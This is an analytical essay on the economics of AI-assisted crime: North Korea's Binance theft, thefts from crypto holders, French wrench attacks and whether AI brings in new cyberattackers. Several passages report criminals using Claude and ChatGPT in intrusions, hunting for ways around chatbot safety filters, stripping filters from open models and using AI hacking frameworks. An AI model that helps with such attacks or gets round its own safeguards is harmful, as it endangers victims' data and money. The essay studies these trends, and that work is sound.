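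Skilled people are North Korea's scarce resource. The country is thought to have thousands of hackers, selected early and trained at special institutions, but experts told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members. If 12 people worked on Binance for the full five months, the theft took 60 person-months of labour. They kept about $3.6 billion after the freezes, or $60 million per person-month. Even if the theft took ten times as many people, it brought in $6 million per person-month.

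Small thefts could not have brought in as much. At 2026's median of about $400,000, the team would have needed 9,000 thefts to make $3.6 billion, and DefiLlama listed only 377 for almost the whole year. All the other thefts on the list added up to only $2.5 billion. Small targets would make sense for such a team only after it ran out of large ones.

The team can also afford many failed attempts. If North Korea made 58 attempts on Binance and only the last one worked, it could have spent up to $62 million on each and still broken even. One success is too few to estimate the success rate, and the same hackers were presumably trying other exchanges too. But few private gangs could pay for dozens of failures, or wait from June to October for a target to bring in any money.

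North Korea was attempting thefts of this size long before AI could help. In 2016 its hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. AI therefore can't explain North Korea's preference for large targets, though it may have made them easier to reach.

### What AI changed

According to Binance, the thieves hid malware behind an AI coding tool that the first engineer wanted, and they later misused an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Its account doesn't show that they had AI tools of their own. When a company adopts AI tools, it gives employees new software to download and creates new systems that can reach sensitive ones. Both can raise an attacker's success rate, *r*, even if the attacker's methods don't change.

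North Koreans also appear to use AI to impersonate people. Fortune (2025) reported that North Koreans working in IT jobs at cryptocurrency companies used AI to pretend they were in another country. Binance's security chief, Jimmy Su, has described daily job applications from suspected North Koreans, some using voice changers and deepfake video. Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices and video, told Sabin that North Koreans' share of job applications to its customers rose from one in 343 in 2025 to one in 47 in 2026. Better detection or a change in Pindrop's customers could account for part of this sevenfold increase.

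The claim that AI helped choose targets is an inference. TRM Labs' Nick Carlsen told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor's recent techniques suggest extensive use of AI, and other researchers suspect that it helps the team study companies and find weaknesses. Constantin (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed this, although the article's title, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, presents the use of AI as fact.

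Jardine said that payments left Binance too quickly for a person to have approved each one. That is good evidence of automation, but not necessarily of AI, because ordinary scripts can also send payments quickly. Binance traced the campaign back to June. TRM Labs found that preparations began only 36 hours before the theft, but it was presumably looking only at activity on the blockchain, so its finding doesn't show that AI shortened the work.

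Some of the work still takes people and time. TRM Labs described weeks of manipulation in the April attacks, and researchers suspect that the attackers used face-to-face meetings as well as AI. If AI now handles the research and the first messages, a dozen skilled people can pursue more exchanges at once. That would produce more large thefts before it produced small ones. Four thefts of nearly $300 million or more in one year would fit this explanation, but luck could also explain them.

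### What a freeze does to the return

After the break-in, the thieves' main remaining obstacle was cashing out. Tether, which issues a dollar-linked token, froze $971 million of it 37 minutes after the main withdrawals, and Circle, another issuer, froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) reported that Tether's total later reached nearly $1.57 billion. Together with smaller freezes by other services, this put about $2.8 billion, or 44% of what the thieves took, out of their reach.

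A freeze doesn't always return the money to the victim. White explains that Tether and Circle can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to Binance. Some decentralised services can only stop the thief from moving the coins, which then stay at an address nobody else can use. Binance may therefore lose more than North Korea gains. The thief loses the same amount either way, since both kinds of freeze lower *m*, the thief's share.

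The table compares the Binance theft with the average flaw found in Xiao and colleagues' sweep of new contracts. It assumes that North Korea made 58 attempts on Binance at an invented cost of $1 million each, and it leaves out other costs.

| | Binance | Average flaw in the 2025 sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | $6.36 billion | $1,847 |
| Attack cost | $58 million | $1,738 |
| Profit with no freeze | $6.30 billion | $109 |
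| Profit with 44% frozen | $3.50 billion | −$704 |

If 44% of the stolen money is frozen, a target must be worth about 1.8 times as much for an attack to break even, whatever the size of the theft. That rules out targets that were barely profitable, but Binance was worth so much more than an attack on it cost that even a far larger freeze would have left a profit. A freeze would have had to stop about 94% of the money to make Binance less lucrative than Bitget, assuming the thieves kept everything they took from Bitget.

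Small thefts are also less likely to be frozen. Tether would probably not act within 37 minutes over $1,847, and a thief can exchange that sum for ether in seconds. Selling $2.4 billion of dollar-linked tokens in half an hour would move prices sharply in most markets. Freezing therefore costs large thieves the most in practice, but not enough to make small targets more attractive.

The thieves took dollar-linked tokens even though issuers could freeze them. Once the thieves were inside Binance's systems, taking these tokens took almost no extra effort, so even a small chance of keeping them made them worth stealing. The choice therefore counts less against the remaining-cost prediction than it seems to. The thieves emptied five wallets of XRP, another cryptocurrency, in the first four minutes and then moved on to other coins, including bitcoin. Starting with XRP fits the prediction because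 no issuer can freeze it, but the thieves may simply have started with the wallets they reached first.

### Laundering several billion dollars

The thieves still have to launder the money that has not been frozen. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets in the first days, and the money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) reported that $2.7 billion had been frozen and that the thieves still held roughly $2.4 billion. That leaves almost $1.3 billion, which the thieves may have laundered, converted into other assets or lost.

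Moving coins between wallets is easy to automate, but turning them into ordinary money requires other people. White names money mules, private brokers, laundering services in China and Russia, and exchanges that barely check identities. Exchanges used to be much easier to launder money through. In 2020, hackers from Lazarus, the wider North Korean group, stole $5.4 million from a small Slovakian exchange and opened at least two dozen anonymous accounts at Binance itself within hours, according to Reuters' *How crypto giant Binance became a hub for hackers*.

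The launderers' capacity could limit how much North Korea gains from another big theft. North Korea stole about $2 billion in 2025. If its launderers can handle that much a year, $3.6 billion would take them almost two years, and the money from any further theft would have to wait. A state can wait longer than most criminals, but the delay gives investigators more time to find the coins, which may also lose value.

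A state may also have less need to cash out. White cites a 2025 report in which an international sanctions-monitoring team found that North Korea had used dollar-linked tokens directly in deals for military equipment and copper. An ordinary thief can rarely spend millions that way. The fixed cost of cash-out, *k*, may therefore be lower for North Korea than for a private gang, though North Korea risks having the tokens frozen for as long as it holds them.

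### Did better code push these thieves towards staff?

The record of North Korea's hackers doesn't show them moving from exploiting software flaws to deceiving staff as flaws became scarce, so it doesn't support displacement as an explanation for the Binance theft. CertiK reviewed nearly a decade of North Korean operations and concluded that the main way in "has rarely been code. It has almost always been people", according to Modern Consensus. Most of the operations began with fake investors, fake job interviews or malicious code that a developer had to download. CertiK sells reviews of smart contracts, so it has no obvious commercial reason to play down the danger from flawed code.

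The timing also doesn't fit displacement. The Bybit theft took place in February 2025, before AI agents could profitably find smart-contract flaws and before owners had reason to fix them faster. Thefts that exploited code were rising in 2026, so thieves had not run out of flaws. Deception increased while flaws were still plentiful, which fits cheaper impersonation better than displacement.

Safer code may be part of why these hackers kept their methods. Losses in decentralised finance had been falling since 2022, so a team that was good at deception had little reason to learn to exploit software flaws. AI could now make the switch easier by searching for the flaws itself. If North Korea begins to steal large sums through software flaws, cheaper attacks will have moved it towards targeting code, contrary to the displacement prediction.

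The clearest displacement in this case happened inside Binance. After security staff replaced the first engineer's computer in June, the thieves targeted another engineer there, using the same kind of deception and better information. Hesseling's review found that offenders shift most readily to targets they already know, and these thieves had spent the summer getting to know Binance's staff.

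## Theft from individual cryptocurrency holders

Unlike Binance, most people who keep their own cryptocurrency have no guardian. If thieves target people instead as software flaws become scarce, these holders should be among the first victims. Thefts from them roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and violent robberies have since become much more common in France. Better security elsewhere may explain part of the rise in thefts, but it doesn't explain the rise in violent robberies well.

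### More thefts, smaller sums

Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025, about three times as many as in 2022, according to Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025). The thefts affected at least 80,000 victims. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reports that the total taken fell from $1.5 billion in 2024 to $713 million in 2025. That is an average of about $4,500 per theft, far below the $811,000 median on DefiLlama's list for 2025.

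More thefts and smaller sums fit the smaller-target prediction. But the two comparisons start in different years, so they don't show how much the average theft shrank in 2025. A single case may also distort the total. In April 2025, someone took about $330 million in bitcoin from one holder, according to DSHR's Blog (2025). If Chainalysis counted that theft, it made up 46% of the year's losses, and the other thefts averaged only $2,400.

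Finance Magnates' *Crypto Hacks, Theft Hit $3.4B in 2025, North Korea is Top Threat* points out that the number of possible victims was growing too. If the number of wallets also tripled after 2022, each holder's risk stayed the same. Chainalysis calculates victims per 100,000 wallets, and ForkLog's *Losses from crypto hacks reached $3.4bn in 2025* (2025) reports that this rate was highest on Ethereum and Tron, but it compares the rate across networks rather than over time.

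AI agents can't have started the rise, because in late 2025 they could still barely cover their costs by robbing smart contracts, and most of the year's thefts had already happened. Simpler AI tools may have helped thieves impersonate people before then. Chainalysis mentioned deepfake videos in mid-2025, alongside malware and other deception, but didn't count the thefts that involved deepfakes, according to The Block's *Chainalysis warns crypto criminals could net $4 billion in 2025* (2025).

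Displacement is a more plausible explanation for these years. Losses in decentralised finance fell after 2022, while personal wallets' share of all stolen value rose from 7.3% in 2022 to 44% in 2024. The total changed little, so the amount taken from individuals rose about fivefold. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto criminals now pay 14x higher fees to evade detection, Chainalysis reports* (2025), Chainalysis suggested that better security at exchanges might be pushing attackers towards individuals, but also cited wider adoption as a cause. Nobody has shown that the people robbing individuals used to rob exchanges.

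### Fewer phishing cases, larger losses

CertiK listed fewer than half as many phishing incidents in the first half of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, but losses fell by only 11%, to $366 million. Four incidents made up about 85% of those losses. CertiK concludes that attackers have moved from mass campaigns to deceiving a few carefully chosen victims.

Most of that 85% probably comes from one theft. In January 2026 a fraudster took more than $282 million from one holder, according to Yellow's *How One Person Lost $282M In Crypto Despite Using Hardware Wallet Security* (2026). The $330 million theft of April 2025 would also have made up most of the losses in the earlier half-year. If CertiK classed both thefts as phishing, the remaining losses hardly changed, at a little over $80 million in each period. The average remaining loss still rose from about $620,000 to $1.4 million, so the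 shift towards richer victims doesn't depend on the two largest thefts.

CertiK's finding is compatible with Chainalysis's because the two companies look at different thefts. CertiK listed 132 phishing incidents in six months, while Chainalysis counted 158,000 thefts in a year. CertiK's list therefore leaves out nearly all the small thefts, which may have kept growing in number in 2026.

Phishing fell, although the displacement prediction implies that it should have risen. While CertiK's phishing count fell by 69, its count of all other incidents rose by 68. The close match is probably a coincidence, but some thieves may have switched from targeting people to targeting code as code became cheaper to attack. Phishing seems to have stayed lower, since CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) shows 12 phishing incidents in October, compared with 22 a month in early 2025.

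AI could lead fraudsters to keep targeting rich cryptocurrency holders or to target people with less to take. Suppose a fraudster spends 20 hours talking to each target and succeeds once in 50 tries. Each theft takes 1,000 hours, so he manages about two a year and must choose rich people. If AI handles the conversations and he spends only 12 minutes on each target, a theft takes 10 hours and he could commit 200 a year, but he would need 10,000 targets. If he had a list of 10,000 rich holders, he would use AI to tailor an approach to each of them. Otherwise, he would use it on anyone who might own cryptocurrency, and most of his victims would have little to take.

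Information about who owns what therefore becomes more valuable to criminals when AI lowers the cost of talking to targets. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* predicts that AI agents will run thousands of fake romances and investor meetings at once, but it gives no example of this happening.

### Robbing individuals through code

Thieves can also rob individuals without deceiving them. Coldcard, a small device made by the Canadian company Coinkite, keeps bitcoin keys offline. A 2021 software update made its recovery phrases, the lists of words that can restore a lost key, much easier to guess. Thieves used this flaw to take about $116 million from more than 5,200 addresses over a few days starting on 30 July 2026, according to *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

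The first wave took 1,083 bitcoin from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes, or about $59,000 from each. The third took 208 bitcoin from 1,912 addresses, or about $7,000 from each. Once a thief can guess the phrases, robbing one more address takes almost no extra effort, so even small holdings are worth taking. The thieves still seem to have started with large holdings, perhaps because they expected owners to move their money as soon as the news broke. Different thieves may have carried out the later waves.

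Coinkite believed in August that the attacker had found the flaw with AI. The National's *How a hidden flaw in Coldcard wallets* (2026) reports that the company had run a leading AI model over the same code a few weeks earlier and the model had found nothing. A similar weakness in older software wallets led to losses of more than $5 million from May, according to TechSpot (2026). In both cases thieves stole from individuals by exploiting old code, so a rise in thefts from individuals doesn't always mean that thieves have stopped attacking software.

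### Robbery and kidnapping

Some thieves threaten or hurt holders until they hand over their coins. The industry calls this a wrench attack, after a web comic in which attackers use a $5 wrench to force someone to reveal a password. Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, found news reports of 105 such attacks between 2014 and 2023, of which 70 succeeded and 29 failed. They explain that robbers have trouble forcing other rich people to make large bank payments, whereas a cryptocurrency holder can often send everything at once.

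CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) counted 52 attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. In Europe they rose from 14 to 39.

| Attacks | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 33 |
| Rest of Europe | 4 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 25 | 13 |
| Total | 39 | 52 |

Outside France, attacks fell by a third. The French increase may also be smaller than it appears in CertiK's data, which include only cases that CertiK can verify from public sources. The French interior minister reported 77 incidents in the first half of 2026, up 71% from 45 a year earlier. CertiK's list covered 22% of the official French total in 2025 and 43% in 2026. If coverage had stayed at 22%, the list would have had 17 French cases and 36 cases worldwide, slightly fewer than the year before. Official definitions may be broader than CertiK's, but better reporting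 could account for the whole worldwide increase in its count.

CertiK's financial total rose almost twelvefold to $124 million, but that includes unpaid ransom demands. Chainalysis counted only what the attackers got and put it at just over $30 million, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026).

### Does better security lead to violence?

CertiK's 2025 report argues that stronger encryption and better devices make hacking more expensive, so frightening the owner becomes the easier way to get the money. In rational-choice terms, this is displacement to a different method. The argument is plausible for a well-protected wallet, since no device can protect a key that its owner unlocks at gunpoint. CryptoUK's *The Rise of Crypto Wrench Attacks* gives a rare account of offenders changing methods, describing a crime network that started out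 hijacking phone numbers and committing online fraud.

The figures fit this argument badly. Wallet makers sell the same devices everywhere, so better devices can't explain why attacks multiplied in France and fell elsewhere. Attacking software was also getting cheaper in 2026. And the attackers don't look much like former hackers. CertiK describes organisers who recruit young men through messaging apps for a fixed fee, and several dozen of those arrested in France were minors. Ordekian and colleagues searched about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums, including several popular with hackers, and found no reports of wrench attacks, though their search predates the French wave. Many of the attackers may have moved from other kinds of robbery or be new to crime.

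Leaked data better explains the concentration in France. Prosecutors suspect a tax official in the Paris area of selling files in 2024 that listed the addresses and holdings of rich cryptocurrency holders. In January 2026 the tax-reporting company Waltio disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. Chainalysis considers the leaks the most likely cause. However, accurate files should have helped robbers choose victims better, yet the share of attempts worldwide that led to a payment fell from 67% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026, according to The Block.

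Copycat attacks could explain the fall in the success rate. In January 2025 kidnappers seized David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet company Ledger, cut off one of his fingers and demanded €10 million. Police rescued him, but robbers across France could learn from the case that such people existed and might pay. Chainalysis recorded only a handful of violent cases in France before 2025, then 19 that year. It attributes the falling success rate to a larger and less selective wave of French attacks. This is roughly what we would expect if newcomers were copying the crime without the original gangs' information.

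Visible wealth also matters, but it explains earlier peaks in attacks better than the 2026 rise in France. Ordekian and colleagues found the most attacks in 2018 and 2021, around the times bitcoin's price reached record highs. In 2026, however, attacks in France increased while coin prices fell.

### Back to places and police

Unlike a hacker, a robber has to reach the victim in person. Routine-activity theory was developed to explain this kind of crime, and the ordinary guardians it describes, such as residents and alarms, matter again. In April 2026 a father near Montpellier fought off a gunman. When intruders tried to break into the family's home nearly six months later, an alarm stopped them and police arrested three suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *French Crypto Family Faced 5am Break-In Attempt* (2026). The theory also helps explain why attacks cluster where identifiable holders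 live near willing robbers, but not why France had so many robbers.

A bank might act as a guardian by delaying or questioning a large payment, but a person who holds his own keys has no intermediary to do so, as the researcher Lukasz Olejnik notes in The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026). CertiK recommends wallets that delay large withdrawals or need approval from someone elsewhere. These measures restore some of the money's inertia, in Cohen and Felson's terms. Robbers might respond by holding victims until the delay ends, but the robbers would then be exposed for longer. Chainalysis already sees this exposure as a reason for robbers to prefer home invasion to kidnapping, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026).

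Robbers also face a much greater risk of arrest than hackers. By mid-2026 French authorities had made about 200 arrests and indicted 88 people, compared with 77 recorded incidents. Third Way estimated three enforcement actions per 1,000 cyber incidents. Some of the French arrests concern older attacks, and each attack involves several people. But even if five people took part in every attack, the number of arrests would be about half the number of participants.

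Suppose each member of a crew of five has a 50% chance of arrest and would pay $200,000 to avoid it. The crew's expected punishment is then equivalent to a loss of $500,000 per attempt. If 67% of attempts succeed, the crew needs about $750,000 from each success to break even, and if 26% succeed, it needs $1.9 million. Few crews can have made that much in early 2026. One British victim lost about $24 million, and if Chainalysis's total includes him, all the other successful attackers made little more than $6 million between them.

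Robbers may keep going because arrests come late. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) reports that five men held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes near Le Mans on 8 January 2026, and that police did not detain seven suspects until late November. *Crypto : un homme interpellé pour un home jacking à 900 000 euros* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that an arrest for the March robbery of €900,000 in bitcoin from a couple near Paris also did not come until November. If offenders think mainly about being stopped on the spot, as Cornish and Clarke's theory assumes, they would give little weight to arrests that come months later. Police pressure may have briefly reduced attacks. According to *Crypto Crime : Wrench Attacks are Evolving into Sophisticated Criminal Enterprise, Report Claims* (Crowdfund Insider, 2026), CertiK attributed a dip in February to French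 police action in late January, but attacks rebounded in March.

The people who plan the attacks also face less risk than those who carry them out. Moroccan police arrested one suspected organiser in June 2025, but the attacks in France continued. *La gendarmerie démantèle un réseau d’enlèvements liés aux cryptomonnaies* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 French police identified three men suspected of ordering attacks through social media from their prison cells. An organiser who is already in prison, or who lives abroad and hires teenagers for a fixed fee, loses little when a robbery fails, even if everyone he sent is arrested.

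## Whether AI has brought in new attackers

Some of the young men who robbed French cryptocurrency holders may have been new to crime, but AI probably did little to recruit them, since the robberies required no computer skills. Attacks on the computer systems of companies and government offices are a better test of the prediction that AI brings in new attackers, because most people used to lack the skill to carry them out. AI-assisted attacks on such organisations rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Newcomers could have caused the rise, but so could experienced criminals carrying out more attacks.

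### Three explanations for more attacks

Suppose 100 criminals each break into ten companies a year, and the total then doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The increase could come from 200 newcomers who each broke into five companies. It could also come from the original 100, who might have made twice as many attempts at the same success rate, or made the same number of attempts but succeeded twice as often because they could now get into well-defended companies. All three explanations give the same total, but only the first would confirm the entry prediction. Researchers could use other figures to distinguish between the explanations.

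| | New offenders | Old offenders attacking more | Old offenders reaching harder targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Rises | Steady | Steady |
| Break-ins per attacker | Steady or lower | Rises | Rises |
| Share of victims with good security | Steady or lower | Steady | Rises |

Counting attackers is the difficult part. Murphy and Stone point out that investigators have often identified hackers by human habits, such as how they build an attack or which malicious software they reuse. AI could make these habits a less reliable guide. A hundred people using the same AI tool may look like one group, and one person whose AI writes new code for every victim may look like several. Arrests would be better evidence, since police can find out when a suspect started and what the suspect could do without AI, but arrests often come a year or more after the crime.

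### What criminals told one another

Beginners often ask for help on open hacking forums, so a wave of newcomers should be visible there. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for words such as "GPT" and "Claude". They kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software grouped these by topic. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others.

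The researchers found that AI mostly helped people who could already program. Experienced users saved some time by asking chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine. Beginners couldn't tell which part of the AI's code was wrong or how to get it fixed, and they were better off with the ready-made attack scripts that forum members had traded for years. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw. Chatbots sold specifically to criminals attracted many requests for free access but hardly any reports of success.

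The safety filters on ordinary chatbots also seem to have discouraged beginners. After 2024, forum users complained that ways around the filters were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Models run on people's own computers had weaker filters, but they were slower and much less capable.

The researchers also had an AI model label the discussions. It marked only 106 of them, or 0.1%, as describing someone who had overcome an obstacle with AI. This count could have directly measured how many new attackers had entered, but when the researchers checked the model's detailed labels, almost all were wrong.

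The security expert Bruce Schneier expects AI to bring in many more new attackers. In Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, he argues that AI lets people carry out attacks without the skill they used to require. Ready-made hacking tools had already begun to do this for "script kiddies", who use programs they don't understand. Schneier adds that long training usually gives people a professional conscience, which he says is why murderous doctors are rare, and that AI lets people skip the training.

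The forum study suggests a reason to doubt that AI has brought in new attackers. If ready-made tools had already let unskilled people attack, a chatbot that still requires some programming knowledge adds little. Schneier's argument is stronger for AI agents that carry out an attack with almost no guidance, but few forum users were discussing those in 2025.

A product manager at a security company argues in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* that novices gain the most from AI because they start from nothing. Even if that is true in relative terms, it may not bring many new people into cybercrime. A beginner whose income from crime rises from $50 to $500 a month has gained tenfold and still has no reason to leave a legal job. An experienced criminal who goes from $5,000 to $10,000 a month has only doubled his income but gained far more money.

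Open forums don't show what closed gangs do, and someone who makes money with AI has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that earlier tools soon led to a trade in guides and paid help, and that they found no such trade for AI-run attacks. This reply is fairly convincing for beginners, who need the help, but weaker for ransomware affiliates, who can get support from the gang that rents them its software.

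The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. Forum members had begun using Claude widely for programming, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Many people announced that they had finished a program with AI, then found they couldn't make money from it.

The entry prediction implies falling profits, and low-level fraud offers better evidence of them. Forum members used AI to produce e-books, fake profiles and websites full of advertising in bulk. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and members complained of too much competition. One discussion of personal finances included low-paid manual work alongside income from fraud. Google's AI summaries also cut visits to the advertising sites, so competition isn't the only cause of the falling profits.

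Data from Anthropic also suggest that criminals used AI mainly for programming. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the users had used AI to write malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. But Anthropic may have banned some people for writing the software before they had a chance to use it. The figures also don't show how many of these users were new to crime.

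### Programmers who lose their jobs

New offenders may be skilled workers. In Ehrlich's model, a fall in legal pay can lead people into crime even if attacks get no cheaper. Suppose a programmer earns $90,000 a year and could make $40,000 from crime after allowing for the risk of punishment. He has no financial reason to switch. If AI replaces him and the best job he can find pays $30,000, crime would leave him better off.

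Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may turn out to be through employment, as layoffs and a weak job market push skilled developers towards fraud and hacking. Forum discussions about AI and employment increased sharply from mid-2025, and one user wrote that freelance web development no longer provided a living. Such complaints show why someone might turn to crime, but not that anyone did, and the people who made them were already on a cybercrime forum.

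Criminal earnings may fall too. In 2026 many forum members reported lower prices for programming work, presumably because AI could do more of it. If the programmer's expected income from crime dropped to $25,000, he would do better to take the $30,000 job. Layoffs should therefore lead more people into kinds of crime where programming is only a small part of the work.

Programmers who do turn to crime would be hard to recognise as newcomers because their attacks would look like the work of experienced criminals. Investigators could easily conclude, wrongly, that existing offenders had begun to reach harder targets.

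### One person doing the work of a team

A campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic in and out of an organisation's network, shows how much a person of limited skill can now do. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud business AWS, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices that required no second proof of identity, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

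Amazon's investigators concluded that the attacker gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to easier targets. They had good evidence for the failures because the attacker left working notes on a publicly accessible server. The notes record repeated failures against systems that were up to date or closed to outsiders, and describe one victim's most important systems as well protected. The investigators inferred the move to easier targets from the overall pattern, but it is plausible because trying another firewall took almost no effort.

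The campaign also fits the unwatched-target prediction, because the victims' basic defences were weak, and it counts against the idea that AI let this attacker reach harder targets. It is less clear whether the attacker was new to crime. Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium, which included the ability to run standard hacking tools, and didn't report any criminal history. The break-ins looked like preparation for ransomware, but Amazon mentions no ransom, so we can't tell whether the campaign made any money.

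In the second case, an unknown person stole 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government systems, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The Israeli security company Gambit Security discovered the theft and at first thought it had lasted about a month from December 2025. In its full report in April 2026, Gambit extended the period to mid-February and counted nine government organisations among the victims, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

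AI-assisted work accounted for about 75% of the remote commands in the Mexican attack, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Investigators thought one person had worked at a pace that would normally take more people. This is evidence that AI lets an attacker do more, but it would suggest that AI brought in a new attacker only if that person had previously been unable or unwilling to commit such a crime. Nobody has established who the attacker was.

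The attacker in the Mexican case left conversations with Claude where Gambit's researchers could find them online, and the FortiGate attacker left notes on an open server. More careful criminals would have hidden such records, and their victims might never learn that AI was involved. The best-documented AI attacks therefore probably come from less skilled people than the average AI attack, which makes entry by novices look more common than it is.

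### The rise of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend themselves against hackers, had seen little increase in major incidents by its 2026 conference. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said there that the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about as many as in October 2025. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) adds that most of these now came from foreign governments, so the count is weak evidence about new criminals.

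Software companies began releasing fixes at record rates after June, but on 22 September Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November he wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws increase in line with the number being found.

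Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because victims often discover break-ins late and the statements are about different things. If criminals who used to work by hand switch to AI, AI-assisted attacks increase even if the total number of attacks stays the same. The reported findings include no count of attacks or attackers.

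Companies in Japan must tell the country's Personal Information Protection Commission when intruders may have obtained personal data. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives monthly counts and shows how many people each leak affected. The table leaves out leaks that affected 100,000 to a million people and those of unknown size.

| Reports received in 2026 | All reports | Reports per day | Up to 100,000 people affected | Over 1 million people affected |
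|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to August | 961 | 6.3 | 864 | 14 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 229 | 5 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 588 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. The whole previous financial year had only 1,256 reports, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

The daily rate of leaks affecting over a million people rose 15-fold between the April–August period and October, while that of leaks affecting up to 100,000 rose 6.5-fold. If the increase came mainly from beginners attacking small, poorly protected firms, the small leaks should have multiplied fastest. The 15-fold figure is based on only 36 reports, and a company with millions of customers doesn't necessarily have good security, but the increase was clearly not confined to small victims.

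The 830 reports may also come from fewer than 830 attacks. If intruders break into a contractor that stores data for other companies, both the contractor and its clients may report it to the commission. A few break-ins at large contractors could therefore produce many reports. The figures are provisional, and they exclude government bodies and most financial and telecommunications firms.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. But in October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office described the use of AI to study and break into targets only as a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).

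The speed of the change suggests that the attackers were already offending. British card counterfeiters took about two years to move abroad, whereas an active hacker can take up a new tool in an afternoon. But speed alone doesn't rule out newcomers, who can also arrive quickly if someone else has done the difficult work, as the customers of DDoS-for-hire services did.

### What changed after the forum study

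The forum study's data end two months before the rise that the NCSC reported. In the meantime, two of the obstacles that had held beginners back shrank. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available AI hacking frameworks, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These frameworks are programs that direct AI agents through an attack, and their developers originally meant them for testing an organisation's own defences.

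Open models matter because users can remove their safety filters. In 2025 a beginner had to choose between a good model that often refused to help and a poor one that would help. By late 2026 open models were good enough to exploit many known flaws for less than $100 each.

Resold access lets criminals use a commercial model without opening an account in their own names. It was already common on the forums in 2025, and in 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw more sellers who took the money and provided nothing. Beginners are probably the easiest customers to cheat, so resold access may have helped experienced criminals more than beginners.

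The frameworks may do the most to bring in new attackers, because novices on the forums preferred ready-made tools to writing their own with a chatbot, and a framework is a ready-made tool with AI built in. Martin reports that Artex is the framework attracting the most attention, that attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned of its use by both criminals and state-sponsored hackers. Professional state hackers are not new offenders, so their use of Artex doesn't count as new attackers entering.

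The forum study is therefore out of date as a description of the tools, but its finding about who benefits may still be right. The same approach could test whether frameworks such as Artex have brought in beginners. If they have, many forum users should now be asking for help with them, and others should be selling guides and set-up services. Nobody has yet published a study of forum posts from the autumn that checks for this.

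The NCSC's assessment is consistent with existing offenders attacking more. In its annual review chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. The agency's November findings also give little sign that attackers were reaching harder targets, since none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The frameworks set off alarms easily, so well-monitored networks should be poor targets for now.

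### Organisations that are slow to update

Murphy and Stone expect the main victims to be what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. Many of these have been spared until now because skilled attackers were scarce. AI defence tools may not help them much, because someone has to install the tools and act on the results. Part of the harm falls on customers whose data leak, so the organisations have less reason to pay for better protection.

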